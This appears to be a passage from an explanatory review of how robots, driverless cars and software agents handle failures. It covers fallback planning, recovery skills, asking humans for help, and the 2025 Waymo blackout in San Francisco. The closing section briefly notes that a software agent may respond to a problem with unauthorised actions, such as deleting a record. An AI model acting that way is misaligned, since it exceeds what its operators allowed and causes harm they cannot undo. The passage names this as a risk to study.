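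However, pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23 per cent of the missions in the main tests. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, which made the tests harsher than most real corridors. In further tests, a Jetson Orin ran the language model and controlled the simulated robot in real time. The model took an average of 26 to 92 seconds to answer, depending on the task and the computer's other work. Since the deadline is at most 10 seconds away, the robot would normally have stopped well before the answer arrived.

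AESOP could use a similar clock to start a default escape if its language model answers too late. An answer that arrives in time could still be outdated, because the model assesses the scene as it was at the alarm, and another drone may land on the blue box while the model is reasoning. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) warns of the same problem among pedestrians, where a safe manoeuvre can become unsafe during the wait.

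Two other systems depend less on a timely answer. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a planner produces new paths 5 to 20 times per second. A slower model takes 1 to 2 seconds to recommend one, and the system applies this advice to similar newer paths, giving it less weight as it ages. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a driving model that can always produce a valid path in a single pass and adds written reasoning only if there is time.

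### Predicting the result of each option

AESOP's language model chooses an escape from a description of the scene. *ForkCast* presents a system that predicts the results of its options before choosing one. It works with a frozen vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm, and has three options:

- Continue with the movements that the model has proposed.
- Move the camera to a better view and ask the model for new movements.
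- Plan a new path to the target object and grasp it again.

For each option, a second network predicts features of the camera image 64 control steps ahead. A small scoring network then estimates how far the task would have progressed by then, and the robot takes the option with the highest score. The system has no separate alarm because continuing is one of the options. To train these networks, the researchers returned to the same starting state several times and recorded what happened after each option.

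They tested the system on five simulated tasks. In some attempts, a pillar blocked the camera's view of the target, and in others the target slipped 4 centimetres sideways. The table shows success rates from 30 attempts per condition, or 60 for the two disturbances together.

| Method | No disturbance | Target slips | View blocked | Both disturbances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen model alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
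| Camera repair on a fixed schedule | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Arm repair on a fixed schedule | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Random choice | 53.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Best option, found by trying all | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Predicting the results clearly improved on the frozen model alone. The advantage over the best fixed repair is less certain, because the two methods succeeded in 18 and 13 of 60 attempts respectively, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely (20 to 43 per cent and 13 to 34 per cent). Without further training, the system also raised success under disturbance from 0 to 21.7 per cent for one other robot model and from 5.0 to 23.3 per cent for another. After training on 360 real recordings, it improved success in all four settings on a physical robot, with 30 trials per method in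 each setting.

For the last row of the table, the researchers ran every option from the same simulated state at each decision and kept the one that made the most progress. The robot still succeeded in fewer than a third of the disturbed attempts. Choosing options by prediction worked almost as well, so better predictions would add little unless the robot also had better repairs to choose from.

Each decision took 1.44 seconds on a workstation graphics card, not counting the time to construct the repairs or move the camera. Raising the real robot's camera took about 5 seconds, and the robot examined the alternative views before every decision, even if it then chose to continue. An object that rolls off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

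The score also measures task progress, not danger, so it would not penalise an option for hitting someone's hand if the object still moved closer to its goal. Designers could add a hazard forecast like the one Lou and colleagues use to choose where to roll back. A moving robot would also need to keep every option available while it computed the scores, and AESOP's shared opening steps could make that possible.

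## Composing new fallback goals and routes

AESOP's planner computes new escape paths at every step, but each path leads to a recovery set that engineers listed before the flight. If a drone has to divert over a district that nobody surveyed, it may have no listed landing place within reach and need to find its own.

Such a drone needs a new goal, a destination that nobody listed, such as a particular flat roof. AESOP produces only new routes to listed destinations. In other emergencies, a machine needs a new skill. For example, a robot arm that has only learned to put pencils into a box may have no way to free a jammed one.

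*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that finds new goals during normal operation and computes routes to them after a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm.

### Finding goals and naming harms in advance

The slow models do their work before anything has gone wrong:

1. Engineers describe one or more fallback strategies in words, such as landing on a building roof.
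2. During normal flight, the drone sends a camera image to Molmo, a vision-language model that can point to things in a picture. In a simulated city, the researchers asked it to point to empty, horizontal roofs, and it returned seven points.
3. The program combines each point with the measured depth there and with the camera's position and orientation. This gives three-dimensional coordinates, which the drone stores as a possible goal.
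4. A language model receives an image or a description of the surroundings and lists kinds of harm that could occur there, such as "near human", "high temperature" or "worker injury".
5. An embedding model turns each harm into a list of numbers, and the program calculates how closely a scene must resemble that harm to count as unsafe.

The drone can repeat the process when it enters a new area. If engineers already know the area, they can run the process before the flight.

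### The cost of resembling a harm

AESOP's fast detector compares a scene only with normal experience, while FORTRESS also compares it with named harms, and an unfamiliar object matters to FORTRESS only if its description resembles one of those harms.

Let h be a kind of harm with embedding eₕ, and let e be the embedding of a scene's description. The comparison uses

s(e, eₕ) = 1 − (e · eₕ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₕ‖).

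The fraction is the cosine similarity. Ganai and colleagues call the whole quantity s "similarity", which is confusing because a larger value means the scene and the harm are less alike.

To set the threshold, engineers collect descriptions of scenes that the robot can handle, with embeddings e₁ to e_N. For each harm, the threshold Δₕ is the largest value for which at least a chosen share α of these scenes satisfy

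s(eᵢ, eₕ) ≥ Δₕ.

With α = 0.95, at least 95 per cent of the safe scenes are that unlike the harm or more so. The cost of being at position x is then

θₕ(x) = Δₕ − s(e(x), eₕ),

where e(x) is the embedding of a description of the objects within a set distance of x. A positive cost means that the surroundings resemble the harm more than nearly all the safe scenes do, and the planner must keep out.

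In this example with invented numbers, the harm is "worker injury" and the threshold is 0.40. A ladder has a cosine similarity of 0.52 to this harm, so s is 0.48 and the cost is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08. The robot may pass close to the ladder but must not hit it. A person on a ladder has a cosine similarity of 0.69, so s is 0.31 and the cost is +0.09. The robot must keep its distance because it could knock the person down.

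Ganai and colleagues report the same distinction in tests with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The system treated a ladder and a person as safe separately but linked a person on a ladder to worker injury. It can make this distinction only if the object detector reports the combination. The detector in these tests searches images for phrases it receives as text, so a person or a model must first supply the phrase "person on a ladder".

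Because each harm has its own threshold, a longer list can also cause more false alarms. With α = 0.95, the threshold for one harm flags up to about 5 per cent of the safe scenes used for calibration. Ten thresholds could together flag up to 50 per cent if they all flagged different scenes. Engineers can set each threshold to flag fewer scenes, but the system will then miss more dangers.

A short list, by contrast, can miss hazards. If a hazard resembles none of the listed harms, its cost stays below zero and the planner treats it as an ordinary obstacle, even though a novelty detector might have flagged it. The researchers therefore asked several language models for up to 50 harms in a drone's surroundings. As the list grew, the system's ability to rank dangerous scenes above safe ones generally improved or levelled off. With the best embedding models, it ranked a random dangerous scene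 above a random safe one more than 90 per cent of the time. That measure covers every threshold, so it does not show how many false alarms a list of 50 harms would cause at the threshold a robot used.

### Planning a route after the alarm

After the alarm, the drone has to reach one of the stored goals while avoiding every region with a positive cost. This is known as a reach-avoid problem. For a path with positions x₁, x₂ and so on, the planner looks for the smallest possible value of

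maxₜ maxₕ θₕ(xₜ).

The path must start at the drone's current position, end within a small distance of the goal, and satisfy the drone's dynamics. The term h covers the listed harms and ordinary collisions, which have a separate penalty. Because the formula takes the maximum, safety elsewhere on the path does not offset passing through a fire.

If the result is zero or less, the path is acceptable. Otherwise, the program goes through the fallback strategies and tries other goals until it finds an acceptable path. If every strategy fails, the program can log which hazards ruled them out, which may help an engineer later, but the drone still needs a last resort. Simply flying the path with the lowest positive result would be risky, because the result measures how similar two descriptions are, not how bad the harm would be. A small resemblance to "worker injury" may matter more than a large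 one to "low visibility".

In the experiments, the program used a rapidly exploring random tree, a standard planning method. The tree starts at the drone's position and grows in short steps towards randomly chosen points. The planner discards any step that enters a forbidden region and stops when a branch reaches the goal. A separate controller then flies the drone along the path.

Ganai and colleagues prove that the flight stays out of the forbidden regions if the drone never strays more than a distance η from the planned path. The planner must widen the keep-out distance l around each hazard to l + η′, where η′ is larger than η. The steps must also be short, because a straight line between two permitted points can cut across the edge of a forbidden circle. Each step must be shorter than

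2√((η′ − η)² + 2(l + η)(η′ − η))

for every hazard, and shorter than ρ − η, where ρ is the radius of the goal area.

The real drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from listed harms and 10 centimetres from other obstacles, and its goal areas had a radius of 50 centimetres. If it could stray by 10 centimetres and the planner added 20 centimetres to both required distances, the limits on step length would be about 115 centimetres for harms, 45 for other obstacles and 40 for goal areas (calculated). The planner used 10-centimetre steps, well below all three.

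The proof covers errors in flying the path. It assumes that the system has found every hazard and correctly located and classified each one, and that the drone can stay in the goal area once it arrives.

### Results in simulation and on a real drone

In the CARLA simulator, the researchers placed people, fire engines, traffic cones and cars on some of the roofs, and a drone had to land on a safe one. FORTRESS produced a safe and successful plan in more than 90 per cent of cases. In the rest, every roof had something dangerous on it, so no safe plan existed for that strategy.

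Ganai and colleagues compared this method with two simpler planners, which received the same goals from Molmo. One was based on AESOP and kept 2 metres from all physical objects, but its routes entered dangerous areas, such as the space around a fire engine or a party on a roof. The other kept 4 metres from every object it detected, whether dangerous or not, and often found no route at all.

The first comparison is a little unfair to AESOP because the original system uses a language model to choose among the possible escapes, and that model might have rejected a roof full of people. The simulation shows that a single safety distance for all objects works badly, since a distance large enough for a fire rules out too many harmless places.

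Because the drone also had trouble identifying distant objects, it followed at most 15 steps of its plan before looking again and planning a new path. If its original goal turned out to be unsafe, it tried other goals nearby.

For the physical test, the researchers set up five buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, one had cars parked on top, one had a roof garden, and one was empty. The drone landed on the roof garden. The landing shows that the components can work together on a real machine, but the researchers don't report a success rate over repeated flights. The drone also relied on an external motion-capture system for its position, as in the AESOP flights.

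### How long each part takes

The researchers timed the components in the drone experiment:

| Component | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---:|
| Molmo finds goals | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash lists harms | Before the alarm | 3.7 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists harms | Before the alarm | 15.7 s |
| Calibration with OpenAI's embedding model | Before the alarm | 5.4 s |
| Safety check | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
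| Route planning | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

The drone needs only one model for the advance work, which takes about 15 seconds in total with Gemini or about 27 with Claude (calculated, assuming the steps run one after another). If the drone started this work only at the alarm, it would have much the same problem as a drone waiting for GPT-4 to reason about the scene. Newer models may be faster, but the duration hardly matters as long as the work is finished before the alarm.

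The 1.3 seconds for planning matter more, because a drone moving at 3 metres per second covers nearly 4 metres in that time. The standard deviation was 0.55 seconds, so if the times follow a normal distribution, about one plan in 40 takes more than 2.3 seconds. A quadrotor can usually hover while it plans, but Maguire and colleagues' car would have to start braking before it had a route. The safety check also depends on detecting objects, and the published timings don't include a separate figure for that step.

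FORTRESS does not require the normal flight path to stay within reach of a stored goal, so the nearest suitable roof may be too far behind by the time the alarm goes off. AESOP's planner could solve this by treating the roofs that FORTRESS finds as recovery sets, if it could finish its calculations quickly enough as the list of roofs changed.

### Choosing the embedding model

The safety check's accuracy depends heavily on which embedding model computes the costs. Ganai and colleagues tested eight models on written descriptions of scenes involving drones, boats and cars, and on observations from the walking robot. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the system's accuracy on safe scenes and its accuracy on dangerous ones, so guessing would score 0.5.

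In every domain, at least one embedding model scored above 0.90, but the best one differed by domain. One model reached 0.97 on the boat data but only 0.73 on the walking robot's data, where it did worse than reasoning models that judged safety directly from a description of the scene. The claim that the method beats direct prompting on real robot data is therefore true only with a suitable embedding model.

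Engineers can calibrate the thresholds using only safe scenes, but they need dangerous scenes to find out which embedding model will recognise danger. They have to collect or stage these, as the researchers did when they put cables and a blue spill in the robot's path. A model that does well on those scenes may still do badly on other hazards. Engineers could instead run several embedding models and have the robot avoid anything that any of them flags, which would be more cautious but would block more routes.

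Models should also be evaluated on the task they will be used for. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that the model that best classifies whether a robot is currently safe does not always give the earliest or most useful warning. A safety score from still scenes may therefore be a poor guide to which model would help a moving robot most.

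The comparison with direct prompting also has a weakness. In the published example, the prompt described the robot and the scene and asked for a yes or no, but it included no examples of scenes that the robot could handle. FORTRESS learned its thresholds from such examples, which may explain some of the difference. With direct prompting, GPT-4o answered in 0.49 seconds on average, while o4-mini took 2.7 and o3-mini 3.2. A planner may have to check many places, so even at half a second each, the checks would soon take longer than the planning itself.

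### What engineers still have to prepare

FORTRESS can find a roof to land on that nobody listed in advance, but only if an engineer has already included landing on roofs as a strategy. Ganai and colleagues wrote the strategies by hand and suggest that future systems could derive them automatically, for example from aviation handbooks. The planner also needs a correct model of how the drone moves, so if a rotor breaks, the drone may be unable to follow any of the planned routes.

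The program is also limited in how it handles moving hazards. It surrounds each hazard with a region of fixed size, and the researchers leave more flexible boundaries, moving obstacles and disturbances such as wind to future work. In a simple simulation, a skydiver and a box descend towards a drone's landing place, and the drone changes its plan and chooses a building instead. Frequent replanning can handle slow changes, but a fast object could cross the route between plans because the planner does not predict where it will be.

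The stored goals also have to be stationary, like a roof. A car that needs to merge into another lane is aiming for a gap between moving vehicles, a case that Ganai and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

Finally, the system is meant to prevent failures and has no plan for a robot that is already in a collision or on fire. The method of Nguyen and colleagues reduces the harm from failures like a dropped object by choosing safer movements beforehand, but it also doesn't work out what to do once a failure is under way.

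### Recova: developing new recovery skills

A robot arm that has jammed a pencil across the edge of a box has to move the pencil, but its trained policy may never have learned how. The arm may not need a new destination, and returning it to an earlier position would leave the pencil where it is.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, use a language-model agent to develop skills for such cases. The agent writes and revises computer code. It first builds a digital twin of the robot's workstation, a simulation that it adjusts until replayed movements match the real camera images. It then develops skills as follows:

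1. The agent attempts the task in the simulation. Successful attempts become training data for the task policy.
2. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the failure and gives the recovery a short name, such as "push the stuck ring down".
3. It writes and tests a program that corrects the problem, and saves successful programs in a library.
4. Successful recoveries also become training data for a separate recovery policy, which takes the short name as its instruction.

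As in Recovery RL, the two policies are separate, but this recovery policy restores the scene instead of avoiding constraint violations. The same skill may also help in more than one task.

In simulation, the system succeeded in 78.8 per cent of attempts on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark that moves objects or changes the instructions. The best earlier method in the comparison, from *ASPIRE* (2026), reached 71.7 per cent. On MolmoSpaces, which includes picking things up and opening drawers, the system succeeded in 64.9 per cent of attempts and the best earlier method in 38.0 per cent. The earlier methods' results come from other publications, so differences in test conditions may explain some of the gap. The system also had extra time, because the recovery program could take over after the task policy had used up its allotted time. This probably explains little, judging by Landeg and Tambe's tests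 with a doubled time limit.

The researchers then used two-armed robots for four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding mahjong tiles. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Version | Pencil box | Rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial task policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After further training | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
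| With recovery skills as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from further training on the robots' own successes and on human demonstrations. The recovery skills added 8 successes in 80 trials. That is encouraging, particularly because every task improved, but 80 trials are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

Human takeovers also became rarer over successive rounds of data collection in which robots drew mahjong tiles. A person took over in 7 of 8 attempts in the first round and in none of 7 in the fourth. With so few attempts, the true rate in the fourth round could still be as high as 41 per cent (calculated, at 95 per cent confidence). In a later session with four robots, people were in control for 11 per cent of the combined time.

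### How much happens during the failure itself

The robots did not invent a recovery while a failure was happening. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, checked every 10 seconds whether the robot needed help and typically took 4.5 seconds to respond. A failure could therefore go unaddressed for more than 14 seconds while the task policy kept acting.

If the model recognised a problem for which the recovery policy had learned a skill, the robot got one attempt with up to 50 seconds of movement. The vision-language model then checked whether the task could start again. If there was no suitable skill or the attempt failed, a person demonstrated the recovery. The robot could learn a new skill from that demonstration, but only after one to three hours of training on eight graphics cards. Meanwhile, the agent could work on new programs in the simulation.

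This is a good way to make a second jammed pencil easier to handle than the first. The first time, the robot needs either a prepared skill or a person's help. It can wait for help with a jammed pencil, but not while it is falling.

*FRAMES* (2026) describes a quicker option for humanoid robots. After a failure, a language-based agent selects a skill from the robot's existing library and adjusts its settings. It can retry the failed skill, choose a corrective approach or hand movement, let go of something unstable, or request more observations. The combination of skill and settings may be new, but the agent can choose it without more training because the skill already exists. The method cannot help if the library has no useful skill to adjust.

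An agent that develops its own skills can also misjudge why it failed. If a robot fails to open a drawer because its gripper slipped, the agent may conclude that the drawer is locked, stop trying, and carry the false belief into later tasks. *Skeptic* (2026) warns that a wrong explanation of a failure can end the search for a solution.

*ASPIRE* guards against faulty skills by having a second agent independently test each proposed repair before it enters the library. The second agent starts without the first one's history and records which parts worked, which were defective and which it did not test. A failed repair does no harm in simulation, but in an emergency the robot may have to first test a new repair on the person or object it is trying to protect.

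## Asking a person for help

An agent does not have to test an unfamiliar repair on the person it is trying to protect if someone else knows what to do and can tell it in time. When Recova's robots have no suitable skill, they already depend on a person to demonstrate the recovery.

Asking makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible, a person would probably choose better than the agent, and the wait is not too dangerous. Let a be the chance of disaster if the agent decides for itself, m the chance if the person decides, and w the chance that disaster strikes during the wait. As long as all three are small, the agent should ask if

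w + m < a.

Suppose a warehouse robot has stopped in front of a leaking drum, with *a* = 2 per cent and *m* = 0.1 per cent. If each minute of waiting adds 0.01 per cent, the robot can wait about three hours for an answer. A car standing in a junction, where each minute might add 0.5 per cent, can wait about four minutes. A car 1.4 seconds from a collision has no time to ask. The formula leaves out the demand on the person's time, which matters more when mistakes do little harm, as is often the case in software that can undo them.

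### Why small risks multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must stay safe while it is still learning. At each time step, the agent observes a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation, and the agent does it.

Each action has a probability μ(xₜ, yₜ) of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

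μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T).

If each action is 99.9 per cent safe, an agent's chance of getting through 1,000 actions safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An agent that takes 20 actions per second reaches 1,000 in 50 seconds. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through them safely, it needs each action to be about 99.999 per cent safe.

Most theory about agents that learn on the job aims for a low average error. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is an excellent record, but a low average is not enough if a single mistake can be fatal.

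Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.37, the regret is 0.62. They want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The agent has to achieve this without observing μ, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

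### Why occasional help is not enough in general

The agent can learn from an answer only if the advice also applies to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, they assume that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety between the right advice for x and advice borrowed from another situation, x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant, L.

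Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero. This means there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action is at least 99.995 per cent safe, but about 450,000 of them together reduce the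 agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000 (calculated from the construction). For longer runs, the number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions.

### When the agent can learn from its mentor

The proof works because the safe action can follow any pattern from one section to the next. Real mentors are usually more consistent. Suppose a delivery robot asks whether to drive through puddles, and its mentor always says to turn back if the water is deeper than some fixed limit. The robot can then use each answer to narrow down the limit and work out what to do at many other depths.

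One measure of this kind of consistency is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set of possible mentor rules allows every combination of answers. For the puddle rules it is 1, because no such rule turns back at the shallower of two puddles and drives through the deeper one. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking can both approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and no narrow range of situations is too likely. Their result also covers situations that arrive in any order, even one chosen to mislead the agent, if a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension is finite.

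The algorithm needs to know the set of possible mentor rules. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It selects one of the possible rules at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation and gives less weight to the rules that would have answered differently.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action that the selected rule proposes and looks for the most similar earlier question to which the mentor answered with that same action.
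4. If that question is within a set distance of the present situation, the agent acts. If not, it asks, does what the mentor does and records the answer.

Suppose the mentor has driven through a 3-centimetre-deep puddle and turned back at a 12-centimetre one, and the distance limit is 1 centimetre. If the selected rule's action is to drive on, the robot drives through a 3.5-centimetre puddle but asks about a 7-centimetre one. It also asks about an 11.5-centimetre puddle, because the mentor turned back at the similar 12-centimetre one. This test is stricter than the novelty detectors described earlier, which would let the robot drive on because the puddle looks familiar.

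The first two steps limit how often the agent is wrong, and the last two limit how much risk each mistake adds. If L is 0.001 per centimetre, a wrong action within the 1-centimetre limit adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. For longer runs, the algorithm uses a smaller distance limit, so that the total risk from mistakes approaches zero.

### Actions that cannot be reversed

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If a robot drives into a pit, the model therefore compares it with a mentor in the same pit, who could do no better. The model also rewards only safety, so it does not cover an agent that has a job to do.

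*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) addresses both problems. The agent now earns rewards, its actions affect where it goes next, and nobody resets it. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it cannot go back. QWALE avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, while Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask for help.

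The agent and the mentor start in the same place, each follows its own path, and their total rewards are compared. An agent in Hell now has to match the rewards of a mentor in Heaven. Under much the same assumptions as before, the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

The proof treats any drift away from the mentor's likely path as a catastrophe. Suppose each step's reward is at most 1, and an algorithm keeps its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's actions, below ρ for every pattern of danger that satisfies local generalisation. Then, over T steps, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)ρ. Since ρ approaches zero as runs get longer, the average shortfall per step does too.

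The improvement can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the rate of asking after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1, the bound falls to a tenth after 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. With n = 10, this takes 10²² steps, or about 16 trillion years at 20 steps per second (calculated). These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might learn much faster, especially if it started with recorded data. Plaut and colleagues suggest using such data to improve the algorithm, which they say is not ready for practical use.

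### What the guarantees assume

An unforeseen emergency is by definition unlike the agent's earlier experience, so the algorithm will nearly always make the agent ask for help. Safety then depends almost entirely on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the mentor is competent. Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor would probably crash too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no reliably safe mentor exists. Even an excellent driver working as a remote operator may choose badly if the camera does not show a child behind the car.

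The mentor must also answer in time. In both papers, the answer arrives within the same time step as the question, so the environment doesn't change while the agent waits. A robot could approximate this by stopping before it asks, but only where it is safe to stop.

Finally, the agent must correctly calculate how similar the present situation is to earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know L or describe situations in any particular way. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has. If the detector classifies a dangerous scene as familiar, as AESOP's could, the agent acts without asking for help when it most needs it.

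### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis use a version of this arrangement. They drive themselves but can ask remote staff questions. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

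According to Waymo's public account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and it says they worked well in smaller power cuts. According to the company's filing, a car that has asked waits until someone answers.

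The problem developed over several hours:

- From noon, some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
- At 5.46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).
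- At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or recall them to the depot.

In the affected area, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that not all of these stops were at dark signals and that some had ordinary causes such as traffic. It did not say how many were due to unanswered requests, so the total is only an upper limit on that number.

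Accounts of the remaining stops differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes 63 cars stopped in junctions, awaiting human commands. But 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593, which matches the share that needed manual retrieval in Waymo's filing. Some of those cars were parked out of the way. Wang's (2026) *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* also reports that people had to move more than 60 cars.

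The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. There may have been other cases, since the city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator that San Francisco's records cannot fully show the effects on emergency response.

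### When one event makes many agents ask

Waymo told the city that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its entire fleet, CBS News reports. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per person on duty, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). This can work well if cars need help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes them request help at the same time because they run the same software and meet the same unusual signals.

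A simple model shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose that 70 people support 600 cars, each request takes one person a minute, and each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. The staff figure comes from Waymo, and the other numbers are assumed. The cars then make about 55 requests per minute, and the staff can handle 70 per minute, so there is little waiting.

Now suppose a power cut reduces the driving time between requests to 3 minutes. If none had to queue, the cars would make 150 requests per minute, more than twice what the staff can handle. A queue forms and grows until so few cars are still driving that the staff can keep up with their requests. By then, 210 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 320 are in the queue. The average wait is more than four and a half minutes, plus a minute for the answer.

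Plaut and colleagues' theorems limit how often one agent asks for help over a long run, but they do not address many agents asking at once. A fleet with a very low average rate can still send all its questions in the same hour, and the mentor in their model never has a queue.

The overload also affected Waymo's hotline for first responders. A dispatcher at the city's emergency call centre spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in total, the head of the city's emergency department said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. As a result, the people who could see which cars were in the way had trouble reporting them to the company.

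The cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request as independent. Answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time on a car that is still blocked.

It is less clear whether lost connections contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing attributes the delays only to the number of requests. The cause matters because hiring more staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car that cannot contact the staff.

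### One answer for the whole fleet

Most of the requests at dark signals were roughly the same question, so one answer could have served many cars. Waymo says it now gets an internal alert when such requests suddenly increase, and that it can mark a region as blacked out. Wang reports that Waymo's director of product management said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars with this information do not need to contact remote staff at dark signals. In the mentor model's terms, the company adds one answer to every agent's record at once.

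Sharing one answer among the cars is better than hiring enough people to answer the same question hundreds of times, which would take about 150 staff during the power cut in the model above. But the claims about this system are Waymo's own, and if a shared answer is wrong, every car makes the same mistake. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where following the rule for a four-way stop would be wrong. Each car still has to detect the officer itself or request help.

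The blackout setting is also a prepared response to an event that has already happened. An earthquake could block one street, flood another and bring down power lines on a third, so no single response would work. It could also cut the connection. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to make companies prove they can handle an earthquake.

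Local concern continued after the software update. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor asked California for standards on driverless cars in major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars at the Fourth of July celebrations. Like a signal outage, a holiday crowd affects many cars at once, although it doesn't test the fix for dark signals. Later that month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

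A car that asks for help also needs a default action in case nobody answers, like the one AESOP's drone uses when its language model responds late. Waymo's cars had no such default at dark signals, since by the company's account they waited as long as it took. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection. Designers could set a time limit based on where the car is, such as a few seconds in the middle of a junction and much longer at the kerb. The car could also ask while approaching the signal, so that it can pull over before the junction if no answer comes.

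## Software agents that improvise when a task goes wrong

A software agent can often wait hours for an answer without harming anyone, whereas a driverless car that stops to wait may block an ambulance. In many software agents, a large language model runs in a loop, choosing a tool such as a search engine, an email account or a command line, then reading the result before choosing again. Since the model can write any message or program, it can compose a response to almost any problem.

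Speed matters less for a software agent than for a car, but the agent may treat an ordinary event as an emergency, or respond to a real problem by doing something nobody authorised. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's mistake changes nothing outside the conversation, so the user can notice it and discard the answer. An agent may already have deleted a record by the time anyone reads about its mistake.

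### How a late delivery became an emergency

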